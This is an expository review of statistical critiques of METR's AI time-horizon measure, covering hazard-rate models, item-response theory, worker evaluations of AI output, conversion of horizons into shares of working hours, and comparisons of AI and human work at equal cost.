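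Naam's METR horizons are extrapolations, since METR had stopped adding models to its chart. An 80 per cent horizon is also easily distorted. If 15 per cent of real requests were impossible for anyone, perhaps because a file is missing or the request makes no sense, an AI with GPT-5's curve on the rest would have a 50 per cent horizon of 88 minutes instead of 137, and an 80 per cent horizon of less than 5 minutes instead of 25. That would account for a factor of more than five in Naam's factor of 33. If OpenAI's figures refer to the time its own staff would need, the difference between insiders and contractors could account for the remaining factor of six. So the data may be consistent with METR's measurements, but they suggest that anyone who applies METR's horizons directly to work inside a company will expect far too much.

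### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR applied the same method to other domains and found similar exponential trends, though the lengths of the horizons differed widely. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, which Kwa attributes partly to poor perception. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours for software.

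If two domains improve at the same rate, a 40- to 100-fold gap between their time horizons means a delay of three to four years at the original doubling time, or about two years at the rate since 2023. An economist who forecasts from the software horizon would therefore be years too early in predicting changes to office work that depends on reading a screen. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so no single horizon can describe what AI can do across the economy.

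Some collections of tasks may have no meaningful horizon. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why it didn't predict success. When success barely depends on length, the formula gives absurd horizons. With $\beta=0.05$, raising an AI's success rate on one-hour tasks from 40 to 60 per cent raises its horizon from about one second to more than 3,000 hours.

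## Statistical tests of human time as a measure of difficulty

AI models fail more often at METR's longer tasks, which may be because a longer task gives them more chances to go wrong. But longer tasks may also tend to be harder in other ways, such as needing rarer knowledge, and those could cause the failures instead. An economist who wants to predict success on other kinds of work needs to know which explanation is right, because longer tasks may not be harder in those other ways there.

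### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest account in which length is the cause. An AI has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. If $T$ is its 50 per cent horizon, then

$$\Pr(\text{success})=2^{-t/T}$$

The horizon is therefore a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An AI with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. How the work is divided makes no difference, so six ten-minute steps in a row are as hard as one sixty-minute task. The formula suits tasks in which every step is necessary and the AI rarely recovers from a mistake.

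Because the formula has only one parameter, the 50 per cent horizon, $T$, determines all the others. The 80 per cent horizon is $0.32T$, and the 99 per cent horizon is about $T/70$. GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80 per cent horizon of 44 minutes, but METR reported 25 minutes. GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard (chance of failure per minute) implies and, according to METR's curve, more reliable on long ones.

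METR's fitting method may explain part of this mismatch. Alexander Barry explains in a research note for METR (2026) that the penalty METR removed in March 2026 had made every curve too shallow, which generally lowered the 80 per cent horizons. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted the original data with a different procedure and got a steeper curve for GPT-5. On that curve, the 80 per cent horizon is 0.29 times the 50 per cent horizon, close to Ord's 0.32.

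Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, $2^{-(t/T)^k}$, which has a constant hazard when $k=1$ and a falling hazard when $k$ is below 1. He found that $k$ was below 1 for every AI, typically about 0.6, and was 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard.

Three curves through GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon show how much the choice matters. The second and third also pass through its 80 per cent horizon:

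| Length of task | Constant hazard | Weibull, $k=0.67$ | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.5% | 97% | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| 40 hours | under 0.001% | 0.9% | 9% |

The last two columns are similar over the range where METR has most of its tasks, but differ tenfold at 40 hours. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord cites a Weibull estimate of the 99 per cent horizon that is a twentieth of the estimate from METR's curve, and concludes that nobody knows what the horizons are at such high reliability.

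### A falling hazard or a mixture of tasks

A falling hazard could mean that an AI becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, or that the tasks are a mixture of easy and hard ones. If GPT-5 had a half-life of 35 minutes on half of all tasks and 22 hours on the other half, the hazard would be constant within each task, but the overall success rate would be 80 per cent at 25 minutes and 50 per cent at 137 minutes, as METR reported. The overall hazard would fall because GPT-5 would fail nearly all the longer hard tasks, so its remaining successes would come from easy ones.

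Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that whenever the 80 per cent horizon on METR's curve is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon or less, a mixture of constant hazards can produce the whole curve, and so can a mixture of tasks in which the hazard rises.

Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In the invented mixture, two attempts at a 137-minute task both succeed 44 per cent of the time. If all tasks of that length were equally hard, the figure would be 25 per cent. METR's data look much more like the mixture. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83 per cent of cases. The figure would be about 60 per cent if each attempt's chance of success depended only on the task's length.

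Zhao used the repeats to estimate how the hazard changes within a task, and found no evidence that it falls. For nine of the ten strongest models in METR's newer data, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard. That finding is fragile, since it held for none of the ten when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The finding also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

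### Making the same task longer

Zhao tested this last assumption with the experiment that comes closest to settling whether length causes failure. Each problem was a chain of calculations, and at each step the model multiplied the previous result by one listed number and added another. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version, and the first 24 steps were the same in both.

In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one. Success on the shared steps was lower in the long version in all four experiments. The drop was largest for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate fell by 31.5 percentage points when the length doubled from 48 steps to 96.

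Here length caused failure both by adding steps and by making the AI worse at steps it could already do. With Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. With gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half, and asking for more steps probably mattered too. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new problem, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

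The models are small and do one kind of arithmetic, so the results may not hold for METR's tasks. But the results are evidence against treating a long task as a series of short ones, each as hard as it would be alone.

### Error per step and exponential growth

Even so, the simple model of independent steps explains how horizons can grow exponentially without any sudden advance. If an AI makes a fatal error at each step with probability $\varepsilon$, the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of $q$ is

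$$n=\frac{\ln q}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\approx\frac{-\ln q}{\varepsilon}$$

Halving the error doubles the horizon:

| Error per step | Steps at 50% success | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17 | 2% |
| 2% | 34 | 13% |
| 1% | 69 | 37% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 0.25% | 277 | 78% |
| 0.125% | 554 | 88% |

If the error halves every seven months, the horizon doubles in the same time. The 80 per cent horizon does too, because $q$ affects only the numerator. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* (Ududec, 2025) had listed these matching rates among the puzzles in METR's results. Ududec let failures build up as a power of task length and added separate effects for models and tasks. This removed a pattern that METR's fit had left unexplained, in which certain models did unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. A similar pattern among groups of tasks remained, so something those tasks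 share still affects success.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that the last two columns of such a table, the horizon and the success rate on a 100-step task, describe the same progress. The horizon has no upper limit, while the success rate can't pass 100 per cent. Suppose a cheap model always makes twice as many errors as the best one. When their error rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, the cheap model is 69 steps behind on the horizon and 24 percentage points behind on the task. When the rates fall to 0.25 and 0.125 per cent, the gap grows to 277 steps on the horizon but shrinks to 10 points on the task.

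Which gap matters depends on the user. A programmer who checks an AI's code every few hours mainly wants it to be right over those few hours, and will eventually see little difference between the two models. A programmer who wants to hand over the longest possible job will keep paying for the better model. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, on any bounded measure, models on a fixed budget eventually catch up with models whose budgets grow exponentially, provided both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On an unbounded measure, they catch up only if the measure grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, where $C$ is computing power.

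On this argument, the exponential trend in the horizon depends on growth in effective training compute, and it would slow if that growth slowed. By one standard estimate that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving the error takes about 90 times as much effective training compute.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item-response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, offers a way to measure difficulty by something other than time. It estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, success depends only on the difference between the two:

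$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{success})}{\Pr(\text{failure})}=\text{ability}-\text{difficulty}$$

An AI whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73 per cent of the time if its ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88 per cent if it is two units above.

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian compared four statistical models on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs:

| Statistical model | How difficulty rises with human time | What differs between AIs |
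|---|---|---|
| METR's original | Straight line in the logarithm of time | Horizon and slope |
| Shared slope | Straight line in the logarithm of time | Horizon only |
| Model 1 | Flexible curve, the same for every AI | Ability only |
| Model 2 | Flexible curve, with extra variation between tasks and families of tasks | Ability only |

They tested each one on task families left out of the fitting. The shared slope beat METR's original on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, and Models 1 and 2 beat the shared slope on all 12.

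The flexible curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold rise. The new horizons differ from METR's mainly for six AIs that METR placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. The two sets of estimates are nearly the same for the strongest AIs.

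Model 2 also gives each AI an ability score that is not converted into hours. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly ($R^2=0.996$), and visibly better than Model 2's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore show relative ability very well, even if the times on its vertical axis are less reliable. The scores are not a fully independent check, because Model 2 uses human times to estimate difficulty.

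METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why the roughly straight relationship between human time and difficulty should continue beyond that. If difficulty levels off after a day, a small gain in ability could lengthen the horizon from days to weeks. If it rises more steeply, a large gain would barely lengthen the horizon. A method that assumes a straight line would not detect either change.

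### Working backwards from AI results to human time

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) reverses the procedure, using AI results to estimate how long tasks take people. Its version of item-response theory also lets some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. The researchers fitted it to METR's original tasks and other benchmarks, then compared difficulty with human time on METR's tasks. The logarithm of human time rose linearly with difficulty ($R^2=0.81$), and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26. A task three units harder than a typical ten-minute one would therefore get an estimate of nearly two hours.

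On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, 92 per cent of BRIDGE's estimates were within a factor of two of the first human team's solving time. However, Liu and colleagues excluded the puzzles that no model solved, and the fit to the times was only moderate ($R^2=0.45$). On real software repairs, BRIDGE's estimates matched human time bands better than direct guesses by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did. BRIDGE estimates that time horizons double about every six months, close to METR's original estimate of seven.

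BRIDGE's result supports METR's growth rate more than its estimates in hours, because Liu and colleagues used METR's own timings to convert difficulty into hours. The method also can't show that human time is a bad measure of difficulty, because it labels whatever AI finds hard as long. AI is much weaker at operating a computer by sight than at software tasks, so BRIDGE could overestimate the length of a two-minute visual computer task as an hour or more. Its success curves were also much flatter on GDPval's office work than on METR's tasks, and workers' ratings of AI on workplace tasks show a flat curve too.

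### Vague tasks

METR's results on messier tasks showed that it matters which two-hour tasks a tester picks, so human time doesn't capture everything that makes a task hard. When Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts, they noticed that agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for relevant information.

Vagueness is a particular problem because test designers tend to leave out tasks with unclear goals, which are hard to grade. Suppose an AI succeeds at 60 per cent of clear four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of vague ones. On a test with nine clear tasks for each vague one, it would succeed 56 per cent of the time and its horizon would be above four hours. In a workplace with equal numbers of each, it would succeed 40 per cent of the time and its horizon would be below four hours. If longer tasks are more often vague, which seems likely, the test will overstate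 the AI's workplace success most on long tasks.

### Several futures from the same data

The shape of the trend is a separate dispute. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four possible paths of ability over time to METR's results. One gives exponential growth in horizons, two allow that growth to accelerate, and one levels off. All four fit the past results about equally well.

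The paths diverge quickly after that. The exponential path reaches a horizon of 125 years, a threshold some forecasters use for a fully automated programmer, in July 2032 on average. The faster of the accelerating paths reaches it in December 2029, and the levelling path almost never reaches a horizon of even one month. Kwa suggested that results going back to 2019 would count against some of the shapes, but Moss added them and still found similar fits. METR's later figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is evidence against an early ceiling, but a lower limit can't distinguish exponential growth from faster growth.

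Moss also argued that METR's 80 per cent horizons were about ten times too long, because the hardest tasks of any given length lower the average success rate. For the latest model it covered, the first version of Moss's analysis estimated a horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42. Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, and Moss withdrew the claim that METR had measured only typical ones. Barry's analysis gave 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Barry suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The disagreement over the size of the 80 per cent horizon remains unresolved.

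### Ranking, growth rate and hours

The ranking of models is the most reliable result, at least for models whose scores are far apart, but models with similar scores can change order. BRIDGE ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Gemini 3 Pro, while a broader index from Epoch AI ranked it below. In Barry's analysis for METR, leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because of a few research-engineering tasks at which it excelled.

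Reanalyses support the growth rate as a description of the past. They give doubling times of about six months over the longer run and about four months for recent models, in line with METR's own results. The safest interpretation of each doubling is a roughly equal step in ability on software tasks. Reading it as twice as many hours of work requires the straight-line conversion that fails between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the trend for years requires choosing among growth paths that the data don't distinguish.

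These tests give much less support to the horizon's length in hours, the figure an economist would multiply by an hourly wage. Reasonable choices of curve change Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80 per cent horizon by a factor of 2. Correcting for errors in human times might lower the 50 per cent horizon by 30 per cent, though Barry could not rule out anything from no change to a 60 per cent cut. The choice of tasks matters more than either, often by a factor of two in both directions. When Barry replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because those few failures had flattened the fitted curve.

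## Worker evaluations and the step from task length to share of work

In METR's software tests, AI's success falls steeply as tasks get longer. To turn a time horizon into a share of work, an economist has to know whether success falls as steeply in other kinds of work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of work. The MIT group published its first results in April 2026, from about 17,000 evaluations, and released a revision in July with more than three times as many. The paper describes progress as a "crashing wave" if AI goes quickly from failing nearly all tasks of a given length to completing nearly all of them, and as a "rising tide" if success improves gradually at every length.

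### Workers as judges

The researchers had GPT-4 pick out the tasks in O\*NET on which a language model could save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time, and it chose about 63 per cent of the 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote six short examples of each task and checked that a model could complete them using text alone. In one example, a restaurant's till has failed and a server must write three separate bills for a table of five, and in another, a training specialist must design a nine-month leadership programme.

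The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The judges were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each judge confirmed that an example was realistic, read answers from five models, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers did not tell the judges that AI had written the answers.

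Judges scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would view it. A score of 7 meant the answer was minimally sufficient without edits, 8 meant it was of average quality, and 9 meant it was superior. The main analysis counts 7 or more as a success. The July version has 60,845 evaluations, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. The median example would take a person 2 hours 45 minutes, and 60 per cent of the answers succeeded.

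### A nearly flat curve

Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve as METR. When a task was ten times as long, the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) fell by 0.27, which lowered the success rate by about 6 percentage points. When they refitted METR's data with one curve for all models, the log-odds fell by 1.08, four times as much. GPT-5's own curve falls more steeply, by 1.87, probably because combining weak and strong models flattens the shared curve.

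The MIT figures below come from the study's fit for leading models, calculated for August 2025, when GPT-5 came out:

| Length of task | Leading models, MIT tasks | GPT-5, METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 76% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 72% | 66% |
| 8 hours | 66% | 26% |
| 40 hours | 61% | 9% |

In half of the 22 job families, success did not fall measurably with length.

A 50 per cent horizon is very unstable on such a flat curve. In the April version, the leading models of spring 2024 had a horizon of about three hours. The July coefficients put it at about 30 hours, although predicted success on a three-hour task rose only from 50 to 58 per cent. The quality standard matters just as much. When Mertens and colleagues required average quality instead of minimal sufficiency, the April estimate fell from three hours to nine minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025)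 had similarly warned that many of its horizons lay outside the range of task lengths in the benchmarks it used.

### Newer models and the projection

Models released in 2025 beat earlier ones by about 8 points on 15-minute tasks and 9 points on 40-hour tasks, so the whole curve rose. Model size made more difference on short tasks. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) beat smaller ones by 9 points on 15-minute tasks and 6 points on 40-hour tasks.

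The length of task that leading models could complete at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months (about 82 days). This is faster than METR's 131 days only because success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task, a year of progress raises that chance by about 10 percentage points on the MIT tasks and about 33 on METR's. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

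In April they projected that by 2029 AI would meet the minimal standard on most text-based tasks 80 to 95 per cent of the time. In July they projected 88 to 97 per cent by 2030, with near-perfect success at average quality possible by 2035. They call the projections an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

The newest models in the MIT data date from August 2025, and later results cast doubt on that label. The best score on GDPval rose by 37 points between then and April 2026, while the trend in the MIT data implied a rise of about 7.

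### Why success barely falls with length

The test's format is probably part of the explanation. A specialist who spends a week on a leadership programme might produce schedules, budgets and training materials, but the AI only had to describe the programme in 700 words. That is a much shorter job, and judges can't find mistakes in details the AI left out. The study's results for computer and mathematical occupations support this explanation. Their slope was 0.29, almost as flat as the slope for other occupations, so METR's curve can't be steep simply because METR focused on software jobs.

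The selection of tasks may also have flattened the curve. Long jobs often require files, software or conversations with colleagues, and GPT-5 rewrote or dropped any example that needed them. Suppose AI succeeds at 65 per cent of suitable tasks of any length and at no unsuitable ones. If 10 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 60 per cent of week-long tasks are unsuitable, its success rate across all tasks falls from 59 per cent at 15 minutes to 26 per cent at a week, but a test of only suitable tasks shows no fall. The initial screen was also generous. According to the blog post *Rising Tides*, GPT-4 was instructed to consider AI products expected within the next 12 to 24 months.

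Judges may also have been more lenient on longer tasks. On the restaurant bill, which has one right answer, a judge caught a model charging two groups for a whole portion each of a dish they had shared. A judge might accept a weak plan for a leadership programme because there is no single right answer to check it against. Random marking is a less likely explanation for the smaller fall on the MIT curve. As tasks lengthen from 15 minutes to eight hours, success falls by 60 points on METR's curve and by about 10 on MIT's. About five in six verdicts would have to be random to shrink the fall that much.

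Nobody timed people on these tasks, so the times are estimates, and errors in them would also flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR. They consider that implausible, though smaller errors could explain some of the difference. They also ruled out METR's very short tasks as the main cause, because removing them reduced METR's slope only from 1.08 to 0.99.

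The remaining explanation is that longer tasks really do differ between kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues offer a model in which a task of length $T$ requires $N_0T^{\gamma}$ dependent steps. The AI succeeds if it completes them all before making a fatal mistake. If the logarithm of the number of steps it can complete varies from task to task with spread $\sigma$, then

$$\text{slope}=-\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}$$

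The curve is flat if longer tasks contain few extra dependent steps (a small $\gamma$). For example, a plan with ten separate parts takes longer than a plan with one, but a mistake in one part doesn't necessarily ruin the others. The curve is also flat if AI's performance varies a lot between tasks for other reasons (a large $\sigma$), and the slope alone isn't enough to tell these two causes apart.

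Real differences probably account for some of the flatness, because the Remote Labor Index, whose evaluators inspected whole projects, also found that success rates did not fall as tasks got longer. But its success rates were far lower, so economists need to know how high success rates are as well as how they change with task length.

### From a horizon to a share

To convert a success curve into a task share, an economist averages it over the distribution of work. Let $w_j$ be the share of working hours spent on tasks of length $t_j$, $h$ the 50 per cent horizon, and $s$ the fall in log-odds each time the length doubles. The expected share of hours in tasks that AI completes is

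$$\text{share}=\sum_j\frac{w_j}{1+e^{-s\log_2(h/t_j)}}$$

In an invented economy with four lengths of task, the result depends heavily on the slope $s$. GPT-5's slope on METR's tasks is close to 0.58, and the slope for leading models in the MIT study is close to 0.1.

| Length of task | Share of hours | $s=0.58$, $h=2$ hours | $s=0.58$, $h=4$ hours | $s=0.1$, $h=2$ hours | $s=0.1$, $h=4$ hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
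| 15 minutes | 40% | 85% | 91% | 57% | 60% |
| 2 hours | 30% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 52% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 15% | 24% | 43% | 45% |
| 160 hours | 10% | 2% | 4% | 35% | 37% |
| **All hours** | **100%** | **52%** | **61%** | **50%** | **52%** |

Doubling the horizon raises the share by about 9 percentage points on the steep curve but only about 2 on the flat one. On the flat curve, the share would reach 61 per cent only at a horizon of about 48 hours.

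A common shortcut is to assume that AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. In this economy, the shortcut gives a share of 70 per cent at both two and four hours, and 90 per cent at 16 hours. The forum post *sequential coherence a bottleneck in automation* applied it to remote work across the American economy. The post used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate how long each O\*NET task takes, and found that people could do about 80 per cent of the tasks within eight hours, counting kinds of task rather than working hours.

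*Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates each task's share of working hours. O\*NET's surveys record how often workers do each task but not how long it takes. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of tasks and choose the longer one, then solved for times that fit these rankings and filled a typical working day. They multiplied each task's time by its frequency to get its share of hours.

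The choice of weights can greatly change how exposed an occupation appears to be. AI could help with 44 per cent of massage therapists' tasks when supplementary tasks count half, but the tasks it could help with, such as keeping treatment records, take up only 16 per cent of their time. Weighting by hours also changed 11 of the occupations on the list of the 25 most exposed to AI. The task lengths are rough because they are based on a model's rankings, but they come from all kinds of work, whereas METR's come mainly from software.

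### The distribution of task lengths

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the shortcut to AI research. It examines whether AI could keep accelerating its own development without more computing power or human researchers, which depends partly on how fast AI takes over research tasks. Since nobody has a full list of those tasks, Tadepalli estimates the speed from METR's time horizons.

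The estimate assumes that, above four hours, the share of working hours in tasks longer than $T$ is proportional to $T^{-k}$. Tadepalli fits $k=1.31$ to METR's timed tasks. Each time the horizon doubles, AI then automates $1-2^{-1.31}$, or about 60 per cent, of the hours left to people.

The paper compares three sources on task length:

| Source | Tasks | Median length | Longest | Share of hours in tasks over 4 hours |
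|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's timed tasks | 96 | 0.4 hours | 18.5 hours | 74% |
| Open-source developers' own work | 246 | 1.2 hours | 10 hours | 32% |
| GDPval | 1,320 | 4 hours | 605 hours | not available |

None of these is a representative sample of AI research. METR chose its tasks to test AI, and only 15 of the 96 are long enough to use in estimating $k$. The developers' tasks are real work, but that study's researchers asked for tasks of two hours or less. Tadepalli therefore allows $k$ to range from 0.52 to 1.87, meaning that each doubling automates 30 to 73 per cent of the remaining hours.

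In the main estimate, the horizon doubles every 131 days, and better software accounts for 46 per cent of that growth. On these figures, software progress alone would let AI take over about 69 per cent of the remaining research work each year. Jones and Tonetti found that machines in American private business had been taking over less than 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

Tadepalli converts this speed into capability returns, the number of times the ceiling on research output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The tasks left to people set that ceiling. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability returns and efficiency returns to be above one, where efficiency is how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power. The estimates are 3.45 for capability returns and only 1.07 for efficiency returns. Both exceed one in 49 per cent of simulations,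 and Tadepalli concludes that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

The high value for capability depends on the shortcut. On a real success curve, AI still fails at some tasks shorter than its horizon, and as the horizon grows, these failures may decline more slowly than the amount of work beyond it. Let $\beta$ be the steepness of the curve in METR's formula. Once AI succeeds at most tasks, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the remaining work by $2^{-\min(k,\beta)}$. With GPT-5's $\beta$ of 0.81, a doubling automates 43 per cent of the remaining work instead of 60 per cent, and capability returns fall to 2.1.

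With the MIT study's curve for leading models, a doubling automates only 9 per cent of the remainder. With that study's rate of progress and Tadepalli's other values unchanged, capability returns are about 0.56, too low for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's tasks are much closer to AI research than the MIT tasks, so 2.1 is the more relevant figure. But applying the shortcut to office work could produce badly wrong estimates even with perfect data on task lengths.

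### Assumptions behind the conversion

Any such conversion assumes that nobody can split long jobs into shorter ones. Suppose people in the invented economy could divide each 160-hour project into 80 two-hour pieces. With a two-hour horizon and the steep curve, AI's share would rise from 52 to 57 per cent. The 57 per cent figure counts each piece separately and assumes that people can redo the failed pieces and fit everything together at no extra cost.

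Conversions also treat each success as saving all the time a person would have spent on the task. In GDPval, checking the AI's work took 27 per cent as long as doing the task. If the same were true here, letting AI attempt everything would save only about 25 per cent of working hours, despite the 52 per cent share. A firm that used AI only for the 15-minute and two-hour tasks would save about 30 per cent. But a conversion that counts only complete successes omits the time people save by editing an imperfect draft. In the MIT study, answers that scored 4 to 6 were useful with edits but counted as failures.

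Finally, the test tasks have to represent the work. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* cites chess, where the same method would have given AI a horizon of hours or days in the early 1990s. That horizon would have been useless for predicting office automation. The MIT tasks are far more varied, but each came with all the information needed. In *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens told Murray that the success rates do not mean a corresponding share of tasks "can or should be automated today".

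GPT-4's initial screen excluded 37 per cent of O\*NET tasks. If AI can do none of them, a 60 per cent success rate on the rest amounts to 38 per cent of all tasks. The share of hours would be even lower in jobs such as hairdressing, where people spend most of the day on physical work.

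## Experiments that give people and AI the same budget

Task shares and time horizons measure what an AI completes but mostly leave out the resources it used. This omission matters because many models now keep improving as they use more computing power. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, objects that a single score doesn't show how much computing power the tester allowed. The limit matters most for long tasks. According to The Decoder's summary of AISI's results on 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, an AI uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. If a tester stops every model at ten million tokens, nearly all of them will fail the week-long tasks, including any they could have finished with a higher limit.

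Reporting scores without costs can also hide differences between models. On *ASI-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific research, GPT-5.6 scored 40.9 per cent at about \$684 a run and Claude Opus 5 scored 40.7 per cent at \$2,728. On a more intensive setting, GPT-5.6 scored 51.6 per cent at about \$1,550.

### Score curves

A *score curve* shows an AI agent's or a person's score as a function of the money or time spent. The AI's score after spending $x$ is $s_A(x)$, and a person's is $s_H(x)$. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish such curves instead of a score at one budget.

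For a fair comparison, $x$ has to include every cost. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI with human experts on machine-learning research, counts people's time at \$119 an hour and AI's work at the price of its tokens. It charges both sides \$2.50 an hour for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the experiments.

A curve also has to show one agent's results at different budgets. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents had equal budgets for training a model, and those that used more computing did not produce better-rated models. One used 19 GPU-hours and beat two that used about 1,000. But the agents differed in skill, so the comparison doesn't show what any of them would have gained from using more computing.

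METR's July 2026 review describes many ways to reduce a pair of score curves to one number. An invented example shows how these methods differ. Suppose that after spending $x$ dollars an AI scores $4x^{1/4}$ and a person scores $x^{1/2}$. Doubling the budget raises the AI's score by 19 per cent and the person's by 41 per cent.

| Budget | AI's score | Person's score | Human cost of matching the AI | Saving from using the AI |
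|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 | 4 | 1 | \$16 | \$15 |
| \$16 | 8 | 4 | \$64 | \$48 |
| \$64 | 11.3 | 8 | \$128 | \$64 |
| \$256 | 16 | 16 | \$256 | \$0 |
| \$4,096 | 32 | 64 | \$1,024 | −\$3,072 |

The usual measures, score at a fixed budget and cost at a fixed score, can favour either the AI or the person, depending on the budget or score chosen. The AI scores twice as high as the person with a budget of \$16, but half as high with \$4,096. A score of 8 costs four times as much from the person as from the AI, but a score of 32 costs four times as much from the AI as from the person.

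A *binary time horizon*, like METR's standard one, uses a pass mark. The tester finds the score that people reach with a certain amount of work, gives the AI a fixed budget, and records whether it does at least as well. With \$16, the AI in the example would pass if the mark were set at \$50 of human work and fail at \$100. The result doesn't show how far the AI was above or below the mark. A *continuous time horizon* includes that information by finding the amount of human work that reaches the AI's score on the human curve, $s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))$. This still depends on the AI's budget. The AI does \$64 worth of human work with \$16 and \$1,024 worth with \$4,096.

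The *expenditure horizon* uses both curves in full. It is the largest equal budget at which the AI still matches or beats the person:

$$\sup\{x\ge 0: s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}$$

In the example, $4x^{1/4}=x^{1/2}$ at $x=256$, so the expenditure horizon is \$256.

Nobody should spend that much on this AI, though. The saving from using it is what a person would have needed to reach the same score, minus what the AI spent:

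$$\max_x\{s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))-x\}=\max_x\{16\sqrt{x}-x\}$$

The saving peaks at \$64, when \$64 spent on the AI has produced work that would cost \$128 from a person. After that, another dollar buys more from a person, provided the person can build on the AI's work as if it were their own. An employer who switches from the AI to a person at that point pays \$192 in total for a score of 16, while the AI or the person alone would cost \$256.

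The expenditure horizon magnifies small differences in scores. If the AI scored 25 per cent higher at every budget, its horizon would rise from \$256 to \$625. METR warns that the measure becomes unstable when the two curves have similar slopes.

### The NanoGPT experiment

*Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 successive records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. An earlier METR note (2026) had recommended contests of this kind because they resemble real AI research and their public history shows roughly how much human effort each gain took.

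Two leading contributors estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8 per cent improvement, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates by 58 per cent because they were lower than the contributors' own. This gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent speed-up, which costs \$2,400 at \$150 an hour. METR rounded this to \$2,500.

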